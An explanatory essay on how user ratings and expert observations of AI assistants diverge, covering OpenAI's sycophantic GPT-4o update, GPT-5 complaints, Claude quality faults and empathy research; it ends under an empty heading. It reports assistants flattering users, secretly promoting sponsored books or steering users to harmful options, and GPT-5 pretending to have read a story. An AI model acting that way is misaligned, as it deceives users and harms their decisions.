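Researchers can test whether users' ratings would reveal an assistant's hidden aim by adding the aim and changing nothing else. In the experiments on steering and advertising, the ratings mostly would not have revealed it. Ratings can still reflect other differences in behaviour, since users of the accuracy-first assistant at Duke rated it clearly less respectful. Users may also notice a difference that their ratings don't show, as some of the students with a sycophantic chatbot did.

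Researchers can test whether ratings depend on something besides an assistant's behaviour by changing only how the assistant is introduced. If they do, a difference in ratings between two released assistants could partly reflect their reputations. But this experiment can't show how much behaviour affects ratings, because the behaviour stays the same.

To compare the two influences, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. Morabito and colleagues did, because they paired every model with every page in its family. They could therefore estimate

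$$\text{rating after use} = a + b \times \text{strength of the model used} + c \times \text{strength of the model described}$$

where *b* measures how closely ratings follow the model and *c* how closely they follow the introduction. They argue that users' ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself, which would require *c* to be at least as large as *b*. They don't report either number, but their data should be enough to estimate both.

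## Released assistants: developers' tests and users' reports

The researchers in those experiments knew exactly what they had changed, whereas a company updating a released assistant often changes several things at once. It then has to judge the result from test scores, clicks and complaints that may conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of updates that went wrong, with enough detail to judge who was right about what.

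### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. During part of its training, a model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

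Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved.

| Check | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their clicks, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
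| Expert testers | Staff who knew the company's behaviour guidelines talked to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its guidelines discouraged it. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to decide whether a few testers' unease justified holding back an update with otherwise good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

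The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because users' clicks had helped to train the update and were also one of the measures OpenAI used to judge it. If people tend to reward agreeable replies, training on their clicks makes a model more agreeable, and this then shows up as an improvement in a test based on clicks.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the replies of one version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy.

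OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This account and the newspaper's could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the experts had identified the problem, and the company had more evidence than a vague feeling.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as the update was released. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". These complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because even if 99% of users had been happy with the update, 5 million people would have been unhappy.

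The expert testers and the users who complained were right about the model's behaviour. The users in the A/B test may also have reported their preferences accurately, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their approval as evidence that the model was behaving as intended.

Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March one.

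OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem even when A/B test results are good. It planned to let volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and published test results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company scored replies to a fixed set of messages, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, a random sample of the fast model's replies showed sycophancy 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

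The figures from real conversations are more convincing than the offline scores because they don't depend on which test messages OpenAI chose. But a sycophancy score was one of the reward signals in GPT-5's training. If the tests used a similar score, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever that score counted as sycophancy.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, most users lost access to the older model. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the new model colder and harsher, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI staff.

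Some complaints were about things other than warmth. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, one user reports that GPT-4o gave sharp criticism of fiction, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't. Users had complained about GPT-4o too, including a paying user who couldn't use any of the new features OpenAI had shown.

Some early complaints about GPT-5's intelligence were due to a fault in the program that decides which of its models should answer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that this program had been down for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who noticed poor answers that day may have been right about the product, even though the models were working.

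*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Others objected to losing the choice of model, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". Lai calls this loss a key catalyst for the protest, but the study can show only that certain complaints tended to occur together. Someone who resents losing a model may judge its replacement more harshly.

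A blind comparison removes that resentment, because people don't know which model they are judging. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on topics such as sensitive advice and venting. The evaluators wrote their own prompts and saw unlabelled replies from both models. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

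Surge AI calls this preference slight in one place and clear in another. "Slight" is fairer, because if we leave out the ties and treat the conversations as independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

The evaluators reported sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, which supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic. They found GPT-4o less robotic, though they considered more than half of each model's replies robotic to some degree. So people who didn't know which model they were using agreed to some extent that GPT-5 was colder, but they were far from unanimous in preferring GPT-4o.

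The test couldn't measure everything that people had lost, because an evaluator starting a new conversation has no shared history with the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

### Did the newer models lose empathy?

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users again protested that its successors lacked empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave three models the same scripted messages in 14 emotional scenarios and had an LLM judge score the replies from 1 to 10.

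| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the differences in the other two measures were. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

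The study was probably large enough to detect a sizeable drop in the judge's empathy scores. Treating the conversations as independent gives a 90% confidence interval for GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o of about −0.1 to 0.3 points. The judge may not have measured what users missed, which is a bigger concern than the study's size.

There are several reasons to doubt it. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model ChatGPT offered from that generation, and many of the protesters were probably comparing GPT-4o with larger ones. The researchers told all three models to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how they usually respond. The median empathy score was 9 for every model, which left little room for any model to score higher. No clinician had checked the judge's scores, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company.

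The study also had no users, so it can't show which quality they mistook for another. A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still seem cold because of its length or wording. The results do suggest that the newer models were safer in one important way, because they recognised crises more reliably. In a scenario about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

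Clinicians' assessments of the full GPT-5 are broadly consistent with this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the organisation Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

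OpenAI also made GPT-5's tone warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the change added remarks such as "good question" and that the company's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in replies where it hadn't before. Whether that counts as flattery depends on the question and on how the tests treat routine praise.

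The company also had a commercial reason to respond. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In a March 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company acknowledges that problems with tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

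OpenAI was right that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but a sycophancy score doesn't measure warmth, and users had some reason to call the model colder. Their complaints don't show that OpenAI had to make GPT-5 colder to make it flatter people less.

### Faults in Claude that evaluations missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, confirms the decline and traces it to three overlapping faults.

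| Fault | Effect | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | The program sometimes discarded the best next word | From late August; fixes on 4 and 12 September |

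The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing at random among the likely ones. On one type of chip, Anthropic used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but under some conditions it missed the most probable one.

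Anthropic's engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. The following August they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed the faulty shortcut. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score:

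$$\text{fall in average} = \text{share of requests affected} \times \text{fall among affected requests}$$

Misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it reduced accuracy on those requests from 80% to 60%, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for a test of 1,000 questions. In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of requests. The same drop in accuracy would then lower the average by 3.2 points, but only a test running on the affected servers during that hour could detect it.

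Individual users could have a much worse experience than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Someone could get poor answers for hours while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic gives further reasons for missing the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test after an error that a user would notice. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

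The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) relied on Anthropic's report for their accounts of the faults, so the figures for how many people were affected come only from the company.

The users were right that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's evaluations had failed to show it. But many of the complaints in early August, when the only known fault affected 0.8% of one model's requests, were probably about ordinary bad answers. Users couldn't tell from the answers why quality had fallen. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

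### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In a similar case, users complained from early March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic at first couldn't reproduce the problem in its evaluations or its own use. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three causes, all in the product around the model.

The first was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. It reversed the change on 7 April.

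Most users had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. But people often leave a default alone without preferring it, so this did not by itself show that users were content.

The second cause was a bug introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was meant to delete its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore no longer had a record of why it had made earlier changes, and it repeated itself. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic's staff also missed it, partly because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. They fixed it on 10 April.

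The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later used a wider set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users were again right that something had changed, and Anthropic says that those who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. The company's tests were also useful once it knew where to look. The tests had missed the third problem because they were too narrow, and a broader set could correct that.

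OpenAI had a smaller problem of this kind in January 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally did the same at a third setting, meant for harder questions. It reversed the accidental change in February.

### Who clicks and who complains

Users choose whether to rate replies, and those with strong feelings are probably more likely to do so. Suppose an update makes an assistant more flattering. One user in ten loves the change and gives 20% of replies a thumbs-up. The rest mildly dislike it and give 1% of replies a thumbs-down. If everyone receives the same number of replies, 1,000 replies will produce 20 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down. About 69% of the ratings are positive, although nine users in ten preferred the old version.

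Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after a reply, before they have had time to act on the advice. A thumbs-down can still help developers find faults, since OpenAI observes that it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative because people may click it for a correct answer or for a flattering one.

People who complain are self-selected too. The 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The posts are good evidence of why some people were upset, but not of how many were.

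Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities. A later OpenAI analysis, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, found that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million of 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to Futurism, Altman also acknowledged that hundreds of millions of others had got used to ChatGPT validating and supporting them. Many of them might have missed its old manner without posting about it.

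Complaints based on tests that other people can repeat are better evidence than a general impression that a model has become worse, which others can't check. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* includes some users who described testing ChatGPT deliberately. They proposed weak business ideas to see whether it would object, pretended to be a second person, or gave the same prompt to other assistants.

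Users' enthusiasm can also be a sign of a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails alerted OpenAI to behaviour it hadn't seen before. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the people ChatGPT affected badly used it for hours every day, and they would count as successes in a measure of returning users.

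To estimate how common a behaviour is, a company needs a sample that doesn't depend on which users choose to give feedback. OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of GPT-5's replies, but it published no matching figure for how warm those replies seemed to the users who received them.

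## Why users and expert observers disagree

OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, while users complained that it was cold, so they were judging different qualities. But users and observers also disagree when they answer the same question about the same conversation. Suppose a clinician reads a chat and gives the assistant 5 out of 5 for empathy, while Ana, who had the chat, gives it 3. The difference has at least six possible explanations.

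| Explanation | What happened in Ana's case | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | She skimmed the replies and missed the kind remarks | Ask her which of two assistants was warmer |
| Not valued | She saw the remarks, but she wanted a plan | Ask separately whether the remarks were there and whether she liked them |
| Different meaning | To her, empathy means remembering what she said last week | Ask her which replies she was thinking of |
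| Private knowledge | The assistant sympathised with her loneliness, but she wasn't lonely | Tell the clinician how she felt and ask for a new score |
| Expectation | She believes that no program can be empathetic | Change only what she reads about the assistant beforehand |
| Noise | She would have given it a 5 on another day | Ask her again, or ask many more people |

Several of these can be true at once. Most can also apply to the clinician, who may have read carelessly or expected a lot from a well-known assistant.

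### How well the explanations fit the cases

In this table, "yes" means the data support an explanation, "no" means they count strongly against it, and a question mark means they are inconclusive.

| Case | Not noticed | Not valued | Different meaning | Private knowledge | Expectation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and onlookers at EPFL | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| Satisfaction with search conversations | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
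| Exercise coach told not to show empathy | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| Endorsement in emotional-support replies | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes |
| Accuracy-first assistant | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No |
| Chatbot that confirmed students' misconceptions | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Chatbot designed to be introverted | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Chatbot that secretly promoted books | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | No |
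| Supportive "thinking" shown before a suggestion | No | ? | ? | ? | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Faults in Claude | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |

The book chatbot study is the best evidence that people can miss a behaviour. It was large, the researchers asked directly about bias, and concealed persuasion raised reports of bias by only a few points. The exercise coach study is much weaker evidence because three explanations fit: some users hadn't noticed the empathy, at least one didn't care about it, and the study was very small.

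Some entries need qualification. Users of the accuracy-first assistant evidently noticed its manner but may not have noticed its accuracy. The lay raters in the endorsement study were reading strangers' posts, so they had no private knowledge. For Claude, the noise was in Anthropic's tests rather than in users' reports.

Forty of the 66 entries are question marks. Researchers seldom asked users what they meant by a word such as "empathetic", or gave observers the user's account. Random assignment doesn't settle the role of expectation either. It makes expectations similar in every group, so expectations alone can't create a difference between two versions, but they can still affect how users react to each version. If nearly everyone expects an assistant to agree with them, a version that disagrees will disappoint nearly everyone who gets it.

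People may also notice a quality but give it little weight. In Xu and Jiang's customer-service chats, satisfaction correlated at 0.58 with how helpful the agent seemed and at only 0.10 with how sympathetic it seemed. The raters were onlookers, and real customers might have cared more about sympathy. But an assistant could become noticeably more sympathetic without its satisfaction scores changing much.

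### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the *lens model* to describe how people judge things that they can't observe directly. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist guessing the heights of skyscrapers in Manhattan. The tourist can't measure a building but can use what Brunswik called *cues*, such as how many floors it has or how it compares with its neighbours. A cue's *ecological validity* is how well it indicates the true height, and its *utilisation* is how much weight the tourist gives it. Guesses are accurate when the tourist relies most on the most valid cues.

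People judging an assistant's empathy might consider whether it names feelings, asks questions or apologises, and how long its reply is. A clinician may look mainly for signs that the assistant understood the particular situation, while a user may go by friendliness and length, so the two can disagree even if both read carefully.

Other researchers later turned the model into an equation. To apply it here, a researcher would code the cues in many replies and fit two linear models, one predicting the expert's scores from the cues and the other predicting the user's ratings from the same cues. The correlation between the expert's scores and the user's ratings is then

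$$r = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

$R_e$ measures how closely the cues predict the expert's scores, and $R_s$ how closely they predict the user's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions, so it is high when the expert and the user weight the cues similarly. The full equation has another term for agreement based on something outside the listed cues. That term is zero if the two models' errors are unrelated.

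Suppose that $R_e$ is 0.8, $R_s$ is 0.5 and $G$ is 0.4. Then

$$r = 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.16$$

The expert and the user hardly seem to be judging the same thing, although their use of the cues overlaps somewhat. If the user weighted the cues exactly as the expert does, $G$ would be 1 and the correlation would rise to 0.40. It could rise further only if the cues predicted one of the two sets of judgments better.

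$G$ can be low because the two people mean different things by "empathy", or because the user misses some cues. $R_s$ can be low because the user's ratings are erratic, or because they depend consistently on something nobody coded, such as whether Ana really was lonely. Averaging many users' ratings would reduce the erratic part and raise $R_s$, but it wouldn't make users weight the cues as experts do. With $G$ still at 0.4, the correlation would be only 0.32 even if $R_s$ rose to 1.

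Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, use an extended lens model that separates a cue from a person's impression of it. In their study of recordings of actors expressing emotions, the cues were acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, and the impressions were listeners' ratings of how the voice sounded. Applied to an AI assistant, the model would distinguish a user who overlooked an apology from one who read it and thought it irrelevant.

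Bänziger and colleagues also found that listeners' judgments of emotion depended heavily on qualities such as how rough or unsteady the voice sounded, which the acoustic measurements captured poorly. A coding scheme for an assistant's messages could likewise be poor at capturing the qualities that users respond to.

The chatbot studies mostly report how well two groups agreed, without estimating $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$, but other fields provide some typical values. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined results from 49 tasks, such as predicting how long cancer patients would live or whether a company would go bankrupt. The average correlation between judgments and the truth, or whatever stood in for it, was 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and other flaws. The uncorrected averages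 were 0.63 for $G$, 0.73 for $R_e$ and 0.77 for $R_s$, whose product is 0.35. Experts did no better than students (0.37 against 0.40), but the two groups mostly judged different things, so this isn't a fair test of expertise.

In *Dyad Rapport and the Accuracy of Its Judgment Across Situations*, Bernieri and colleagues (1996) examined which cues indicate rapport between two people and whether onlookers use them. Kaufmann and colleagues report that ratings by students who watched videos correlated with the pair's own reports at 0.19 in an adversarial situation and 0.28 in a cooperative one. For the EPFL onlookers, who had only chat transcripts, the correlation was 0.32. Seeing and hearing people evidently doesn't guarantee that onlookers can judge how well those people felt they got on.

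Different observers can also rely on different cues. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts and four LLM judges assessed simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with an AI playing both counsellor and client. The experts criticised the counsellor for being directive and responding to emotions only superficially. The LLM judges often gave credit for respectful tone and clear structure, even when the session had little emotional depth.

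### Expressed and received empathy

Psychotherapy researchers have long distinguished clients' perceptions from observers'. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, adopt Barrett-Lennard's 1981 definition, which describes a therapist's empathy from three perspectives: the therapist's (*empathic resonance*), an observer's (*expressed empathy*) and the client's (*received empathy*).

Expressed and received empathy correspond to an assistant's expressed and perceived behaviour. Resonance has no obvious counterpart. A designer can instruct an assistant to be warm, but that intention doesn't involve understanding any particular user.

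Clients may not notice what a therapist intends either. In the role-played sessions in *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role-Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher when the session focused on emotions than when it focused on solutions (58.4 against 56.3 on one questionnaire). Clients' ratings of the therapists' empathy hardly differed (58.4 against 58.2).

*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* reports a larger gap. Patients gave their clinicians an average of 85 points for empathy, while the clinicians gave themselves 62. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy were more satisfied and less anxious after the consultation, but the clinicians' self-ratings were unrelated to either outcome. Patients and clinicians were rating consultations they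 had both taken part in, so even the participants in a conversation can view it differently.

### Whose ratings predict whether therapy helps

One way to compare clients' and observers' ratings is to see which better predicts whether the client improves. Elliott and colleagues combined 59 groups of clients, totalling 3,599 people, and found an overall correlation of 0.31 between the therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy. They also calculated the average correlation for each way of measuring empathy.

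| Measure of the therapist's empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Empathic accuracy usually means how well therapists can predict how clients will describe themselves on a questionnaire. It was the only measure not significantly related to outcome.

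Clients' ratings of empathy predicted outcome better than observers' ratings did, though not significantly, and there are reasons to expect clients' ratings to have an advantage. Many outcome measures also come from the client, including some ratings of satisfaction, so a client who is generally pleased may give high marks for both empathy and progress. Elliott and colleagues cite an older review in which ratings of empathy correlated at 0.62 with ratings of the therapist's genuineness, so a halo effect is plausible. Clients who are improving may also come to see their therapist as more empathetic. Observers using the early rating scales typically heard only two to five minutes of a session, while clients were present for all of it.

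These results show that clients' ratings contain useful information, but they don't show that clients perceive empathy better than trained observers do. An updated analysis, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), covers 6,138 clients and gives a similar overall correlation of 0.28. It again found that ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than empathic accuracy did.

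Observers' counts of empathetic remarks are a much poorer guide to whether therapy is helping than their ratings are. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples in which coders, mostly observers, had recorded when therapists expressed an understanding of what the client had said or felt. How often therapists did this had almost no relationship with how well sessions or therapy went (r = 0.02). This doesn't prove that such remarks are useless, because therapists may make more of them when a client is struggling.

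In one example from the paper, a therapist guesses why a client has feelings of failure. The client is silent, sighs deeply, pauses for almost nine seconds and then says "no". A coder who counts attempts to express understanding would still credit the therapist for this guess. A confident wrong guess could get full marks even under EPITOME, which also rates strength. An observer who also reads the next message may learn that the guess was wrong, if the user says so.

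All these therapists were human, and people may respond differently to the same words from a chatbot.

### Influence without notice

Li and colleagues use the *Elaboration Likelihood Model* to explain how their exercise coach's empathy could have helped people who didn't notice it. In this theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, persuasion can take two routes. On the *central route*, people think carefully about the arguments, which they tend to do when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to consider it. On the *peripheral route*, they think less about the arguments and rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems likable or expert. Li and colleagues suggest that the coach's warm tone was a peripheral cue.

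This is a possible explanation, but the theory is about how much people think about a message, and it doesn't require them to be unaware of the cues. Someone can buy a watch because a favourite actor advertises it and know that the actor is the reason. The theory is therefore compatible with unnoticed empathy influencing people, but doesn't imply that it will.

The peripheral route also doesn't fit the coaching study especially well. Changes it produces usually fade sooner than those based on careful thought, yet Li and colleagues' main evidence is an advantage that grew over six weeks. They recruited people who wanted to exercise more and so had a reason to think about the advice.

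The researchers could have tested the theory by varying the quality of the advice as well as the warmth. If people were using the peripheral route, warmth should have mattered a lot and quality rather little.

Li and colleagues also mention that people in an earlier pilot study praised the "positive energy" of the two warmer versions. One said the empathetic version "genuinely cares about your well-being". These comments suggest that people found the warmth attractive, but they also show that people noticed it. Because the trends in intention and confidence were also fragile, the study provides very little support for unnoticed influence by the peripheral route.

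The book chatbot that hid its persuasion is better evidence that people can be influenced without recognising it. But the influence needn't have worked through the peripheral route. Although users didn't notice why the chatbot was praising sponsored books, they may have thought carefully about the arguments in its enthusiastic descriptions.

### Whose judgment has authority

One strong position is that users are the authority on an assistant's quality. The assistant exists to help them, and only they know what they wanted and how the conversation affected them. Experts also often disagree about quality. The three psychiatrists disagreed widely, and the experts in the Japanese study had single-rater reliabilities of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. Psychotherapists sometimes take a similar view of their clients. Mad in America, a website about mental health care, reports that the 2018 paper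 by Elliott and colleagues advises therapists to ask clients regularly how they perceive the therapist's empathy and to give those views priority.

The main objection to trusting users' judgements is that users approve of assistants that fail them. Students did much worse with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions than with one that corrected them, yet rated the two about equally helpful. Most people also called an agent helpful when it was secretly steering them towards a harmful option.

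A defender of users' authority can answer that these people were misinformed, and that we should ask what they would think if they knew the facts. Some people who had kept their book changed their minds when they learned it was sponsored. This is a good answer, but it implies that users sometimes need someone else to find out what the assistant did.

The opposite position is that trained observers are the authority on behaviour. They can apply a stated definition, compare hundreds of conversations and check each other's work. They also don't need the assistant to comfort them or agree with them.

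But trained observers may still disagree, and even when they agree, they may misjudge what users felt, as the onlookers in the search study did. Defenders of expert ratings can reply that poor agreement often comes from vague questions, and that clinicians with proper training and a specific form agreed well about chatbots' responses to suicide risk. Averaging experts' ratings also helps. By the usual formula, the mean of eight to ten experts in the Japanese study would have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78.

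These positions are compatible as long as one concerns quality and the other behaviour, because the two properties need different judges. Problems arise when a developer treats users' approval as evidence of how an assistant behaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or treats a count of empathetic phrases as evidence that someone got help.

| Question | Best source of an answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
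| Did the user feel understood? | The user | Politeness, poor memory or a halo effect |
| Did the reply name a feeling? | A trained observer | Careless or inconsistent coding |
| Was it the right feeling? | The user | Feelings can be hard to identify |
| Did the reply endorse a claim? | A trained observer | The reply may only be repeating the user's view |
| Was the claim false? | Whoever has the relevant facts | Sometimes nobody in the study has them |
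| Did the advice work? | A later measurement | Something else may have caused the change |

If Ana says she didn't feel understood, a clinician can't correct her by pointing to a well-phrased reply. She could be misreporting the feeling, perhaps because she is annoyed about something else, but the clinician would need evidence about Ana to show that. She is not an authority on why she felt that way, though. She may believe that an assistant has unusual insight into her when it has only agreed with everything she wrote. Feeling understood also differs from being understood, which may partly explain why empathic accuracy predicted therapy outcomes so poorly.

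An assistant can endorse a false claim whether or not the user notices or likes the answer. If Ana writes that antibiotics will cure her flu and the assistant replies "Exactly, so ask your doctor for some", it has endorsed a false claim. It is hard for her to notice this because she believes the claim. To spot it, an observer needs to read the reply and know some medicine, but clinical training in empathy is of little use.

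Personal claims are harder to judge. If Ana writes that her sister doesn't care about her, she may know much more than any observer about whether this is true. Observers can find it hard to decide even whether the assistant endorsed the claim, as Chi and colleagues' coders found. If the assistant presented the sister's motives as fact, an observer can point out that nothing in the conversation justified such certainty, but can't tell from the transcript whether the sister cares.

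## Evaluating a released assistant from both viewpoints

A company checking whether an update has made its assistant too agreeable needs observers to identify where the assistant agrees with users, and users to say what the conversations were like. It has to answer four questions, each with its own measure.

| Question | Measure | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour present? | Coded transcripts | Trained coders, or an LLM judge checked against them |
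| Do users notice it? | A specific question about the behaviour | The user |
| Do they like it? | A rating | The user |
| Does it do them good? | An outcome, such as whether a problem got better | A later measurement |

### Collecting all four on the same conversations

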